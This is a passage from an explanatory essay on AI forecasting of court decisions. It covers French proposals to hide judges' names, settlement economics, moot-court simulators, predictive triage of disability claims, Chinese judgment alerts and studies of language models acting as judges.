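The USM therefore wants every published decision to omit the names of judges and clerks. It cites a judge whom strangers confronted on holiday about her immigration rulings, and another whom a parent at a school pressed to justify an acquittal, though that parent had seen her name in the press. The working group could confirm only one incident that came directly from the open database, a confrontation with a judge on holiday. Most threats arrive during a trial, before the decision goes online. The group described its support for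 hiding names as a precaution.

Almost all its members backed the proposal. A Senate report in December 2024 and the justice minister in May 2025 had already done so. The new text of article L.111-13 would remove the names of all individuals, along with company names and addresses, before publication. The national bar council opposed hiding judges' names but insisted that lawyers receive the same treatment, so the proposal covers lawyers too. The ban on profiling and its penalties would stay. Publishers and technology companies could pay for versions with fewer redactions under agreements with the Court of Cassation.

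Part of the argument for hiding judges' names depends on the ban itself. In 2017, supporters of publishing the names said they helped lawyers understand and predict rulings. The 2019 law forbade that use, so the working group concluded that the names no longer served much purpose. The Syndicat de la magistrature and several lawyers' unions argued that names also make judges accountable to the public, a principle they trace to article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. In 2018, the sponsors of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale argued that judges, who rule in the name of the French people, cannot claim the same privacy as the parties.

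The working group replies that anyone can still learn a judge's name by attending the hearing, and the parties will have it on their copy of the judgment. But it recommends that copies for other people carry the same redactions as the online version, so a journalist or researcher who missed the hearing would need a legitimate reason to obtain the full text.

The proposal would require an act of parliament. In August 2026, Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* reported that the Constitutional Council had faulted a law on pseudonyms for police officers because its scope was too imprecise. The interior minister asked officials to draft a new version. A law that removed judges' names only from online copies would be a smaller step, but it would also need clear limits.

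In October the far-right magazine Frontières devoted an issue to one judge. Judges' unions protested, and the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, called the judge to offer support, according to RTL's *Aucun magistrat ne doit être menacé ou insulté* (2026). The attack increases sympathy for judges who want anonymity, but hiding names in a database would not stop a magazine from sending a reporter to court.

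### Milder measures and other countries

Courts could announce judges later, which would make it harder for parties to choose a judge and would not require a ban on statistics. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, has long kept its panels secret until the day of argument. If the four-judge court in the example above announced the judge only after the deadline for withdrawing a claim, both claimants would win 50 per cent of the time, and researchers could still publish the judges' rates. The parties would need enough notice to object to a judge with a conflict of interest. Later disclosure would not protect judges from pressure after a ruling.

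Unsigned opinions protect individual judges more directly, because readers know what the court decided but not who wrote the opinion. French panels already offer much of this protection by issuing a single judgment without dissents. The judgment must still list the judges, or it is void under the code of civil procedure. Unsigned opinions do not protect judges who sit alone. Software may also be able to guess an author from writing style, and the working group warns that language tools can already detect such patterns.

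Another option is to publish how much judges differ without naming them. A ministry could report, for example, that the rejection rates of judges in one court ranged from 30 to 90 per cent in comparable asylum cases. This would give appeal courts and parliament evidence of unequal treatment, with little risk to any one judge if the court is large. Applicants would still not know where their own judge fell in that range, so the figures would be more useful for reforming the system than for forecasting individual cases.

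Other countries mostly control profiling, if at all, by limiting access to decisions. Germany generally leaves judges' names in published rulings, but by one estimate its courts publish only about 1 per cent of their decisions, so any statistics would come from a small and unrepresentative sample. Spain publishes many decisions through a central judicial body, in a format that makes bulk analysis difficult, and gives usable data to certain publishers under contract. In 2010 it tried to replace these contracts with paid licences, but its Supreme Court annulled the rules the next year because they had no legal basis. Luxembourg has removed judges' names from published decisions, according to the USM.

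The United States is at the other extreme. Judges' names are always public, federal court records cost 10 cents a page, and private groups offer millions of decisions for free. No specific law limits what companies do with this data. The American scholar Mitchel Lasser, whom the working group cites, objects that market forces therefore determine whether people use it to inform the public, make money or manipulate opinion.

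## What forecasts change for litigants

French judges feared that forecasts would help parties choose a favourable judge. Litigants more often have to decide whether to settle than which judge to seek, and a forecast can affect the decision to settle even if it uses no information about the judge.

### When a case settles

In the standard economic model of settlement, each side compares an offer with what it expects from a trial. *AI and the law* (2024) uses the example of a man whose van explodes and who blames the dealer. He will accept nothing below a certain minimum, and the dealer will pay nothing above a certain maximum:

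Plaintiff's minimum = plaintiff's estimate × stake − plaintiff's trial costs

Defendant's maximum = defendant's estimate × stake + defendant's trial costs

Both estimates are of the chance that the plaintiff wins. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no payment suits both sides and the case goes to trial. This happens when

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × stake > both sides' costs combined

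Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $150,000, or $300,000 in all.

| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Gap × stake | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | $400,000 | $650,000 | $550,000 | Trial |
| 70% | 50% | $200,000 | $550,000 | $650,000 | Settlement |
| 60% | 60% | $0 | $450,000 | $750,000 | Settlement |

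In the first row, each side thinks it will probably win. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. Even when there is a range of payments both sides would accept, they can fail to agree because each holds out for the end of the range that favors it. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), point out that the model assumes this never happens.

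If both sides trust the same forecast of 60 per cent, their estimates match, and they could split the savings from avoiding a trial and settle for $600,000. Even if they trust the forecast only partly, and each moves halfway towards 60 per cent from its original estimate of 80 or 40, they reach 70 and 50 per cent, which is close enough for a settlement.

Some Chinese courts have machines outside that analyse earlier judgments and estimate people's chances in court, according to HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice*. The official aim is access to justice, but the machines also encourage people to settle, which the government likes because it does not want its citizens to sue too often.

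### Experiments on bargaining

The best evidence that forecasts change bargaining comes from Mexico's largest labour court. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave the parties in ongoing cases personalised predictions of the outcome. Settlement rates doubled and cases ended sooner on average, but only when the worker was present. Lawyers may not have passed the predictions on to absent workers, or the workers may have given second-hand predictions less weight.

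In settlement experiments by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, algorithmic forecasts narrowed the gap between the two sides' beliefs, according to Stiglitz. In the model above, a narrower gap means more settlements. Niblett's *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (2025) lists higher settlement rates among the apparent benefits of forecasting tools. Niblett co-founded Blue J, which sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

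A settlement does not show that the forecast was accurate, since two sides that trust the same wrong number will also settle. Forecasts from public records probably help less when the sides disagree about what happened, because the evidence that would resolve the dispute is often private.

### When only one side has a forecast

Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, analyses a perfect forecast that one side can buy and show to the other. A plaintiff who buys it will disclose a predicted win, and the case settles for the full $1 million if the sides have equal costs. If the forecast predicts a loss, the plaintiff keeps quiet, but a defendant who knows about the purchase can guess why and will refuse to pay, so the plaintiff drops the case. Both sides therefore learn the result even if only one reads the forecast.

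Gans concludes that parties who already agree on the odds have no reason to buy a forecast. If both see a 60 per cent chance that the forecast will show the case is worth $1 million, the plaintiff expects $600,000 with the forecast, the same as from settling without it. If the plaintiff puts the chance at 80 per cent and the defendant at 40 per cent, the case would go to trial without a forecast. The plaintiff expects $800,000 with the forecast and $650,000 without it, so the forecast is worth up to $150,000, which is what it would save in trial costs.

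This result depends on the other side knowing that a forecast exists. Gans expects vendors to sell subscriptions rather than single forecasts, and an opponent may not know whether a law firm with a subscription has checked a particular case. A defendant could then use the forecast secretly. Suppose both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 per cent and would settle for about $500,000. If an accurate private forecast puts the chance at 25 per cent, the defendant will pay no more than $400,000, and the plaintiff will still accept anything above $350,000. If the forecast is 75 per cent, the defendant can settle a claim worth $750,000 for $500,000 without the plaintiff knowing about the forecast.

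In both cases the lawsuit settles, as it would have without the forecast, but for less than the defendant would have paid if the plaintiff had also seen the forecast, or for less than the original settlement. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, expects AI to have both effects on negotiations. He thinks quick agreement in the middle of a visible range could become normal, but that sophisticated negotiators will shift the range in their favour by exploiting what the other side does not know.

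### Why tried cases tend to be close

Forecasts also affect which cases are left for courts to decide. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) places all disputes along a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The standard separates the cases plaintiffs win from those they lose. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the case's position with some error.

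Klerman and Lee show why disagreements matter most near the standard. A plaintiff who believes the case lies exactly on the standard estimates a 50 per cent chance of winning. A defendant who places it one standard deviation further towards the defendant's side estimates the plaintiff's chance at 16 per cent. With $1 million at stake, the 34-point gap is worth $340,000, more than the combined costs, so the case goes to trial. If both parties place the case two standard deviations further towards the defendant's side, their estimates are about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the case settles.

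Trials therefore come mostly from close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, fewer cases go to trial, and those that do lie closer to the legal standard. Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs' win rate at trial would tend towards 50 per cent, whatever the standard, if both sides had the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may have more to lose than the patient has to gain, because a loss would also damage the doctor's reputation. Such defendants would settle more of the close cases, and plaintiffs would win fewer than half of the trials.

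The evidence is much stronger for the general claim that tried cases differ from settled ones than for the prediction that plaintiffs win 50 per cent of trials. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed malpractice files and found that 10 per cent of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of claims without one. But nearly all studies of tried cases find win rates other than 50 per cent. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99 per cent of American cases settled, which would mean that the parties' estimates were very accurate. The American settlement rate is closer to two-thirds, and rates in other countries are often 20 per cent or lower. Models in which one side has better information also predict win rates other than 50 per cent, with the better-informed side usually winning more often at trial.

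Win rates are a poor test of Priest and Klein's theory that litigated cases tend to be close, because a rate of 50 per cent could also come from an even mix of certain wins and certain losses. Stiglitz instead used his language model's forecast probabilities for the Supreme Court's 2024 term, in which it forecast 82 per cent of cases correctly. The average forecast chance of reversal was 65 per cent, and few cases looked like certain losses for either side. In criminal procedure, where defendants may appeal on weak grounds because their liberty is at stake, the average was 54 per cent. Stiglitz thinks the results largely support the theory, with a shift towards reversal because the justices choose cases they want to overturn.

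This support is fairly weak. A constant forecast of the Court's average reversal rate would never identify a certain loser either. Stiglitz's model forecasts better than that, but some cases may be in the middle of its range only because the model lacked information the lawyers had. The model also uses the oral argument, which takes place long after the parties could have settled. Stiglitz suggests a better test that compares forecasts for cases that reached the Court with forecasts for cases that ended in the appeals courts.

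Lera and colleagues could compare settled and decided cases because their data on civil lawsuits includes both. About a quarter of the filings with the clearest forecasts came from lawsuits that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the most uncertain filings. That fall fits Priest and Klein's theory. The low share among the clearest forecasts doesn't fit it, but defendants facing near-certain defeat may fail to respond, and judges may dismiss hopeless claims. Part of the pattern also comes from the measure itself, because a nearly certain forecast is usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

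If forecasts help people settle clear cases, the cases that still go to court will be harder to forecast. Using a model could therefore lower its accuracy.

### Suing for a precedent

Some parties care more about the precedent a case would set than about the payment. An insurer facing hundreds of similar claims, for example, may lose far more from a bad ruling than the amount claimed in one case. Let p be the plaintiff's chance, J the stake, L the future cost of an unfavourable precedent and G the future value of a favourable one. Then

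Insurer's maximum = p × (J + L) − (1 − p) × G + trial costs

Suppose J is $1 million, L and G are both $2 million, and each side's trial costs are $150,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the insurer will pay up to $1.15 million to avoid a ruling, and the plaintiff will accept anything above $450,000. If both put the chance at 20 per cent, the insurer's maximum is minus $850,000, so it prefers a trial even if the plaintiff would settle for nothing. The plaintiff also goes to trial, because it expects to gain $50,000.

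The insurer therefore pays to settle the strong claim and gets a ruling on the weak one, although both sides agree on the odds in each case. Over many cases, precedents would come to favour the insurer. Lera and colleagues cite Marc Galanter's 1974 argument that repeat players can choose which disputes to pursue to judgment. Better forecasts would help them choose more accurately.

A campaign group usually has fewer cases to choose from, but it can choose the plaintiff, the court and when to file. It could use a model to forecast how several possible plaintiffs would fare in each court, then file where the forecast is best. These comparisons can mislead because the model is trained on different cases in different courts, so its data don't show how the same case would have ended elsewhere. Lera and colleagues found state courts more predictable than federal ones, probably in part because state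 courts handle many routine claims. A novel claim might therefore be no easier to predict in a state court.

Parties can also withdraw once they know who will hear the case. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, began announcing its panels earlier. Judge Harry Edwards, who sat on the court, said that some parties might settle to avoid certain panels, which would reduce the court's workload, although he disputed that the choice of panel affected outcomes. A campaign group has the same reason to settle if it draws a panel likely to set a bad precedent, but its lawyers must put the client's interests first, and the client may prefer either the money or a ruling.

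A case that will probably lose can still be worth bringing for a group that wants to overturn a legal rule. A case that costs $150,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the group values the new precedent at more than $1.5 million. The precedent would have to be worth more if a loss could strengthen the existing rule.

### Cases that forecasts might discourage

Stiglitz worries that people who rely heavily on forecasts will stop bringing the cases that change the law. Models learn from past decisions, so they are likely to miss a change in what judges are willing to reconsider. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools. Even Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign, doubted that a majority of justices would overturn the precedent that allowed segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model would probably have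 forecast a loss.

Courts usually change the law in small steps, by explaining why an earlier ruling does not apply to a slightly different situation, and they can do this only if someone brings the case. A settlement also produces no written reasons for other people to follow. A 2020 study that Stiglitz cites found that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over online consumer contracts, which had slowed the development of the law. Forecasts did not cause that decline, but it shows how an area of law can stagnate when courts decide fewer cases.

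In a draft on legal technology, Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) were sceptical of outcome-prediction tools. In the published version, which Stiglitz quotes, they warn that predictions will gradually make the legal system less able to adapt.

Litigants may still bring cases they doubt they can win, as Marshall and his colleagues did with *Brown*, and Stiglitz accepts that forecasts would slow legal change rather than stop it. Settlements save money and give courts more time for difficult cases. People who can forecast a court's ruling may also obey the law in the first place. If Priest and Klein are right, the cases that don't settle will be close ones, in which a ruling clarifies the law most.

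The last reply works for unclear law but not for law that is clear and outdated. A challenge to a settled rule looks certain to lose until the court changes its mind, so a forecast would discourage it. Well-funded campaign groups may bring the challenge anyway, but an ordinary litigant has less reason to, because the litigant pays the costs while other people get most of the benefit from a better rule.

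The problem may partly correct itself. Stiglitz suggests that if courts issue fewer rulings, models will have less to learn from and their forecasts will get worse. Parties would then misjudge more cases and take them to court, which would give judges new chances to develop the law. But he sees no guarantee that the process would settle at a healthy level.

Lawyers already discourage clients from bringing weak claims, so the added effect of a forecast depends on how much more people trust a model than a lawyer. Given the accuracy of current models, people have little reason to trust one completely.

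### A 70 per cent forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time

Suppose a model gives many plaintiffs a 70 per cent chance of winning, but only 60 per cent of them win. If both sides trust the model, a $1 million case settles for about $700,000 instead of $600,000, so the defendant overpays by about $100,000.

A forecast that overstates the plaintiff's chance of winning can cause a trial if only the plaintiff trusts it. Suppose a $1 million claim has a 60 per cent chance of success, the forecast is 70 per cent, and a trial would cost each side $150,000. A defendant who puts the chance at 35 per cent would pay up to $500,000 to settle. A plaintiff who knew the true chance would accept $450,000 or more, so the case could settle. A plaintiff who trusts the forecast holds out for at least $550,000, and the two sides go to a trial that a better forecast could have avoided.

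Even a calibrated model may not give the probability used in the settlement model. Suppose Lera and colleagues' system gives a lawsuit a 20 per cent chance of a win, 30 per cent of a loss and 50 per cent of a settlement. If the case does not settle, the plaintiff's chance of winning is 20/(20 + 30), or 40 per cent. But that figure is based on lawsuits that did not settle, and Priest and Klein argued that these differ from the ones that did. Dismissals on procedural grounds also count as losses, so the figure is not the chance of winning at trial.

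The system's rare near-certain forecasts were reliable, but the parties may need a forecast least in those cases, because an experienced lawyer would often recognise them as clear.

### Litigation funders

Litigation funders pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds, and usually lose their money if the case fails. Small errors in a forecast can therefore eliminate their profit. Suppose a funder pays the plaintiff's $150,000 costs in return for 25 per cent of a $1 million award. At a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects to receive $175,000 and profit by $25,000. At 60 per cent, it expects to receive $150,000 and break even.

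A funder can check its forecasts over many cases. If 100 cases were each given a 70 per cent chance of success and only 60 succeeded, the gap would be about two standard errors, enough to suspect the model. A litigant with one case cannot do this and must rely on whatever test results the vendor publishes.

Lera and colleagues did not test whether their model would improve a funder's returns. The model would probably help least with commercial disputes, because cases with a company on either side were among the hardest to forecast. Such cases also tend to last longer, which ties up a funder's money. The model does not forecast the size of an award or whether the defendant can pay it, and a funder needs to know both.

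### Practising for oral argument

Lawyers can also use models to forecast the questions judges will ask. Neal Katyal, who argued against the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, says he prepared with a version of the legal tool Harvey trained on 25 years of the justices' questions. He credits it with predicting a way to win over Chief Justice Roberts, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric*. His victory is weak evidence that the tool helped, since prediction markets mostly put the government's chance of winning below 50% before the argument.

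Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested such simulators more systematically in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*. A moot court is a rehearsal in which other people play the judges. For Supreme Court cases argued in the first half of 2024, the researchers gave language models the facts, the legal question and the transcript up to a given point, and asked what a particular justice would say next. Some models received only a prompt, while others could also search the case files and look up the justices' voting records.

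In *Facts & Fictions*, the same researchers report that human evaluators, including law students, often found the simulated questions as convincing as the real ones. Most models also caught more than 80 per cent of logical errors in seven of ten categories. To test whether the models anticipated the right issues, the researchers generated 27 questions for each opening statement in a sample, three for each justice. Most models touched on more than 60 per cent of the issues the justices had raised, but none covered more than 41 per cent in detail.

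The simulators also challenged advocates too rarely. Even the best ones objected less than 40 per cent of the time when an advocate broke courtroom etiquette, and less than 10 per cent of the time when an advocate made political provocations or began arguing for the other side. They almost never asked hypothetical questions, which real justices often use to test how far an argument goes. A lawyer who practises only with such a tool could be badly prepared for a hostile bench.

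Some of the models came out in 2025 and may have memorised the 2024 transcripts. Newer models may also do better than any of those tested.

Wealthy firms can hire former judges for moot courts, while many lawyers with small budgets rehearse alone. Dale Ho, then a civil rights lawyer, practised in front of a mirror with question cards. Public defenders interviewed in an earlier study saw practice questions as a particularly promising use of AI, and Zhang and colleagues hope that simulators will narrow this gap.

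TaxProf Blog expects the opposite, at least until courts respond. Large firms can spread the cost of AI over many kinds of work, and lawyers who often argue before the Supreme Court have more reason to invest in it. Katyal has argued 54 cases there, while most advocates who appear there argue between five and twenty. The justices also leave a much longer public record than any advocate, so AI can teach lawyers more about the justices than it can teach the justices about lawyers.

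A public defender can already build a basic simulator from a general language model, and Zhang and colleagues have published their code. It is unclear how much better a custom system like Katyal's would be, or whether either is nearly as good as a rehearsal with former judges.

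## Forecasts used by courts, agencies and lawmakers

Courts and agencies can also use forecasts of their own decisions to sort incoming cases, to check a draft decision against the predicted one, or to decide cases outright. Sorting carries the least risk because a mistake usually causes a delay, while a mistake in deciding a case can make someone lose their benefits or freedom.

### Sorting disability claims

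The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who are too ill or disabled to work, and state offices make the medical decision on about two million cases a year. Since a 2006 pilot in the Boston region, the agency has used a model to find claims that the state office will very probably approve and whose medical evidence will be easy to get. It was using the model nationwide by February 2008.

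*The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations*, a 2012 review by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that the model gives an electronic file a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999 when a local office sends it to the state. The model uses only information recorded at the initial application, so the score is a true forecast. According to the SSA's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), staff should record medical conditions in the claimant's own words and be careful with abbreviations, because the software needs complete information.

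Cases above a threshold go to an experienced examiner within one working day. The examiner applies the same standard as in any other case, so a flag speeds up the decision without guaranteeing approval. A medical or psychological consultant checks the evidence before an approval. If the examiner denies every claim in a case, staff remove the flag.

A serious case that the model misses joins the ordinary queue, where the applicant can still win but waits longer. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the median processing time in fiscal year 2020 was 13 days for flagged cases and 100 days for the rest. Some of that gap would exist without the model, because the cases it flags have evidence that is easy to collect.

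Koudou and Dely found that the model flagged between 6 and 7.5 per cent of cases each year from 2015 to 2020. They also found that, among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32 per cent of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that the model finds many of the most seriously ill applicants.

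The flagging system probably also misses many applicants it should flag. In 2015 it flagged 125,000 adult cases and left about 2.1 million unflagged. If only a quarter of the unflagged cases ended in an award, a 4.5 per cent death rate among those applicants would mean about 23,000 deaths within a year, compared with at most 40,000 among flagged applicants. Some of the 23,000 may have been fast-tracked through a separate scheme for certain diagnoses, and others may have become much worse after applying.

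These figures do not measure how often flagged claims succeed. Staff remove the flag from denied cases, so counting awards only among cases that still have it at the end would overstate the success rate. An accurate rate would have to include every case the model ever flagged. Outsiders cannot easily calculate it because the Social Security Administration withholds the data on the ground that publication could give someone an unfair advantage, according to the entry for its *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)* in the government's data catalogue.

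The Inspector General found that each state office originally had its own threshold, set partly to match its workload, so two people with the same score could be treated differently depending on where they lived. In May 2010 the agency flagged 8,946 cases but not 3,692 others with scores in the same range. By September 2011 it had mostly moved to national thresholds, one for each of four types of claim, but it still did not flag 1,046 cases above the threshold for their type. The agency ended the remaining local exceptions that December.

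Courts could sort cases in a similar way. Galli and Sartor, in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* (2023), suggest that court managers could use forecasts to judge how contested a case is and give more resources to cases that might go either way. This requires reliable probabilities for individual cases. Lera and colleagues' model made few near-certain forecasts, so it would identify few easy cases at the level of certainty a court would probably want.

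Latin American courts have mostly used AI to sort documents by subject, which is easier than forecasting. Brazil's Supreme Court developed a system called VICTOR to match appeals with legal issues the court had already classed as generally important. Colombia's Constitutional Court uses PretorIA to help its staff find cases to review among the huge number of fundamental rights rulings it receives. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires went further with Prometea, which suggests a solution to a routine case and drafts the legal opinion for a person to approve.

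### Alerts on draft judgments

Chinese courts have built tools that warn a judge when a draft ruling departs from rulings in similar cases. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on the digitisation of China's courts, explains that courts built them because a judge can know only a limited number of cases, which makes it hard for courts across a large country to decide similar cases alike. China Justice Observer cites two judges of the Supreme People's Court who wrote in 2020 that the public complained about different judgments in similar cases. In 2019 The Diplomat reported that some courts were trying to develop an "abnormal judgment warning".

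According to the University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), a draft can trigger an alert if it departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must first justify it to the court's leadership. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a system at a court in Yibin that sends warnings to higher-ranked courts, where a person decides whether the case needs more supervision.

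An alert that compares a draft with the wrong cases will push the judge towards the wrong result, so it matters which cases count as similar. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* quotes an official definition based on the facts, the points in dispute and the legal issues, but calls it relatively vague. In practice, internal court authorities often decide which cases are similar.

Even an accurate tool for alerting judges to possible errors would produce many false alarms. Suppose judges draft 1,000 rulings, of which 950 are sound and 50 are wrong. A tool that disagrees with 10 per cent of the sound drafts and 80 per cent of the wrong ones would flag 95 sound drafts and 40 wrong ones, so about 70 per cent of its alerts would be false. These false alarms do little harm if judges can look again and keep their drafts, but if they must justify that decision to a superior, some will change rulings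 that were right.

Galli and Sartor argue that judges should never have to give special reasons for departing from a prediction, because the system would then become a way of controlling them. Stern, Liebman and colleagues, in *Automating Fairness?*, also warn that governments' growing interest in algorithms could become linked to attacks on the authority of courts. French lawmakers, who made it a crime to compare named judges using published rulings, were mainly worried about pressure from outside, whereas the Chinese alerts give the comparison to the judge's own superiors.

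### Should a prediction count as a reason?

Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that when a model that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts a win for the claimant, the judge learns almost nothing useful about the case from that prediction.

They argue that the 80 per cent is a frequency in a set of past cases. It applies to future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model was right for the right reasons. Even then, it describes a group of cases rather than the one the judge has to decide.

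A group's frequency applies to one member only if you know nothing else relevant about that member. Bex and Prakken illustrate this with an urn in which 80 per cent of the balls are red. You would normally expect to draw a red ball, but if you know that someone put the red balls in first and the blue ones on top, without mixing them, you should expect the top ball to be blue. Similarly, a judge who has read the file knows far more about the case than its predicted outcome.

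Forecasts are least reliable in hard cases, where a judge most needs help. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are clear and the model gets them all right, while it does no better than a coin toss on the other 40. Its overall accuracy is 60 + 20 = 80 per cent, but its predictions in the hard cases are worthless. The judge has to study a case to find out whether it is hard, and by then has little use for the prediction.

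A model that gives a separate probability for each case partly answers this objection. Bex and Prakken reply that such probabilities may be wrong. Many models do give wrong probabilities, but researchers can check calibration, and Stiglitz's Supreme Court model was fairly well calibrated. Their stronger point is that even a calibrated probability reflects only the information the model received. It also predicts what judges would do, whereas the law requires a judge to give legal reasons.

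The case for consistency is strong, however. People with the same claim should get the same answer, and judges have always looked at what their colleagues decide. If most competent judges would rule one way, that is some evidence that they are right. In a second paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken accept the value of consistency but see no reason to assume in advance that judges are less consistent without algorithms. But there is good evidence that judges in some courts, such as the American courts that decide asylum claims, are very inconsistent.

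Making every judge follow the same model would remove differences between judges, but it would repeat any mistakes in the training data in every case. Text-based models may also fail to treat like cases alike, because a small difference in wording can matter more in law than a large one.

Bex and Prakken then consider a harder case, in which research shows that judges who always follow a model make fewer mistakes than judges who study each file. They compare this with a bank, which can sensibly lend based on group statistics because it cares about its total losses, although each customer wants the bank to look at their own circumstances. They see no objection in principle to relying on the model if a court's aim is to minimise errors in the long run. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and that nobody is close to building such a model.

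This distinction is not entirely sharp, because a claimant who loses through a judge's mistake has not received individual justice either. A large enough reduction in errors would therefore matter even to someone who cares only about individual cases. But measuring that reduction would require an independent way to tell which rulings were right, because measuring agreement with past judges would count their mistakes as correct.

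Bex and Prakken conclude that a prediction can help a judge only through its explanation, and only if the explanation refers to legally relevant facts. That rules out models based on the judge's identity, the court's location or counts of phrases. Older systems that compare cases by legal factors do better on this test. Bex and Prakken cite two for American trade-secret cases, with accuracies of up to 88 and 92 per cent. But people had to code the factors by hand, which is slow, and when a case has already been decided, its outcome can influence the coding.

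A forecast can be a good reason for a judge to recheck a decision. A judge about to refuse a claim that nearly all colleagues would grant may have missed something, or may have a good reason that should be explained in the judgment. The judge can use a forecast this way without assuming that the predicted outcome is correct.

### Training a model on its own influence

Bex and Prakken point out that if every judge followed a model's predictions, its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent, whether or not the predictions were any good. Predictions that judges follow inflate a model's score, as memorised rulings do, even if only some judges follow them. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time on its own would appear to be right 85 per cent of the time if judges followed it in half of all cases.

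Retraining makes this worse, because the model then learns from decisions it influenced. Suppose courts have usually denied a certain type of claim, so the model always predicts denial. Judges' views then change, and judges who decide independently would now grant 60 per cent of these claims. If judges follow the model in 80 per cent of cases, the records will show

Recorded grant rate = (1 − 0.8) × 60% = 12%

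The retrained model will predict denial again, with an apparent accuracy of 88 per cent, although judges who decide independently now disagree with it more often than not. If the model had not influenced judges, 60 per cent of the recorded decisions would have been grants, and retraining would have corrected the prediction. In this example, grants are no longer a majority of recorded decisions once judges follow the model in just one case in six.

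If judges see a model's predictions before deciding cases, nobody can tell whether a rising score means that the model has improved or that judges have stopped disagreeing with it. A court can prevent this by having judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the prediction, then testing and retraining the model only on that sample.

The disability model is also vulnerable to this problem, because the Social Security Administration (2024) routinely refines it. The effect is probably small, because examiners still have to find medical evidence that meets the standard. But they know which cases the model has flagged, and that could influence a borderline decision.

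### Language models that act as judges

An experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, shows how much judging a case can differ from forecasting a court's decision.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave the model an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the case, an international tribunal had convicted a military commander of helping others commit war crimes. They varied whether the commander seemed sympathetic, which should not matter legally, and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction or a reversal. They ran each of the four versions 25 times.

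| Version in which the earlier ruling supported the conviction | GPT-4o upheld it | Federal judges upheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% |

GPT-4o mostly followed the earlier ruling whoever the defendant was, while the judges were much more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Law students who took the same test behaved more like the model than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried many other language models and got largely the same result.

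Using GPT-4o's own decision to forecast the judges' votes on the sympathetic defendant would have given the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Training on published opinions might not fix this, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

Only 31 judges took part, divided among four versions of the experiment. They upheld the conviction more often when the earlier ruling pointed towards reversal than when it supported the conviction, which looks odd. The earlier ruling was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The experiment is good evidence that the model applies a rule more mechanically than judges do, but whether that makes it a better judge depends on how much discretion one thinks judges should have.

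A judge also has to listen to both sides without simply siding with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker language models wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases.

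The facts and the law stay the same, so any change in the decision comes from the arguments. Suppose a model sides with the claimant 80 per cent of the time when the claimant has the better advocate and 30 per cent when the opponent does. That 50-point swing would be worrying, because the side that can pay for better arguments would win more often. A swing of zero would also be a bad sign, because it would mean that the arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis chose cases that divided human judges because such cases have no agreed right answer.

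They also test whether the order of the arguments matters. Liu and colleagues found that the order of the evidence affected predictions in Chinese civil cases, although newer models may be less sensitive to it. Suttle and Lillis cite research outside law which found that larger models, and models trained to reason step by step, are harder to persuade.

Some Chinese platforms draft whole judgments, from the facts to the verdict, using preset templates. The University of Cologne describes these platforms as experimental but growing quickly, and reports that judges at one court in Jiangsu called the result "multiple-choice justice". In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could find out what the strongest models can do without handing case files to a vendor.

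### Rules and AI agents

An agency drafting a rule would like to know whether the courts will strike it down, but none of the studies described so far tested such forecasts. The closest examples are forecasts about presidential measures already before the Supreme Court, such as the prediction market on tariffs and The Economist's SCOTUSbot forecast on birthright citizenship.

A draft rule is harder to forecast, because nobody has sued yet and there are no briefs. The forecaster would have to estimate two probabilities:

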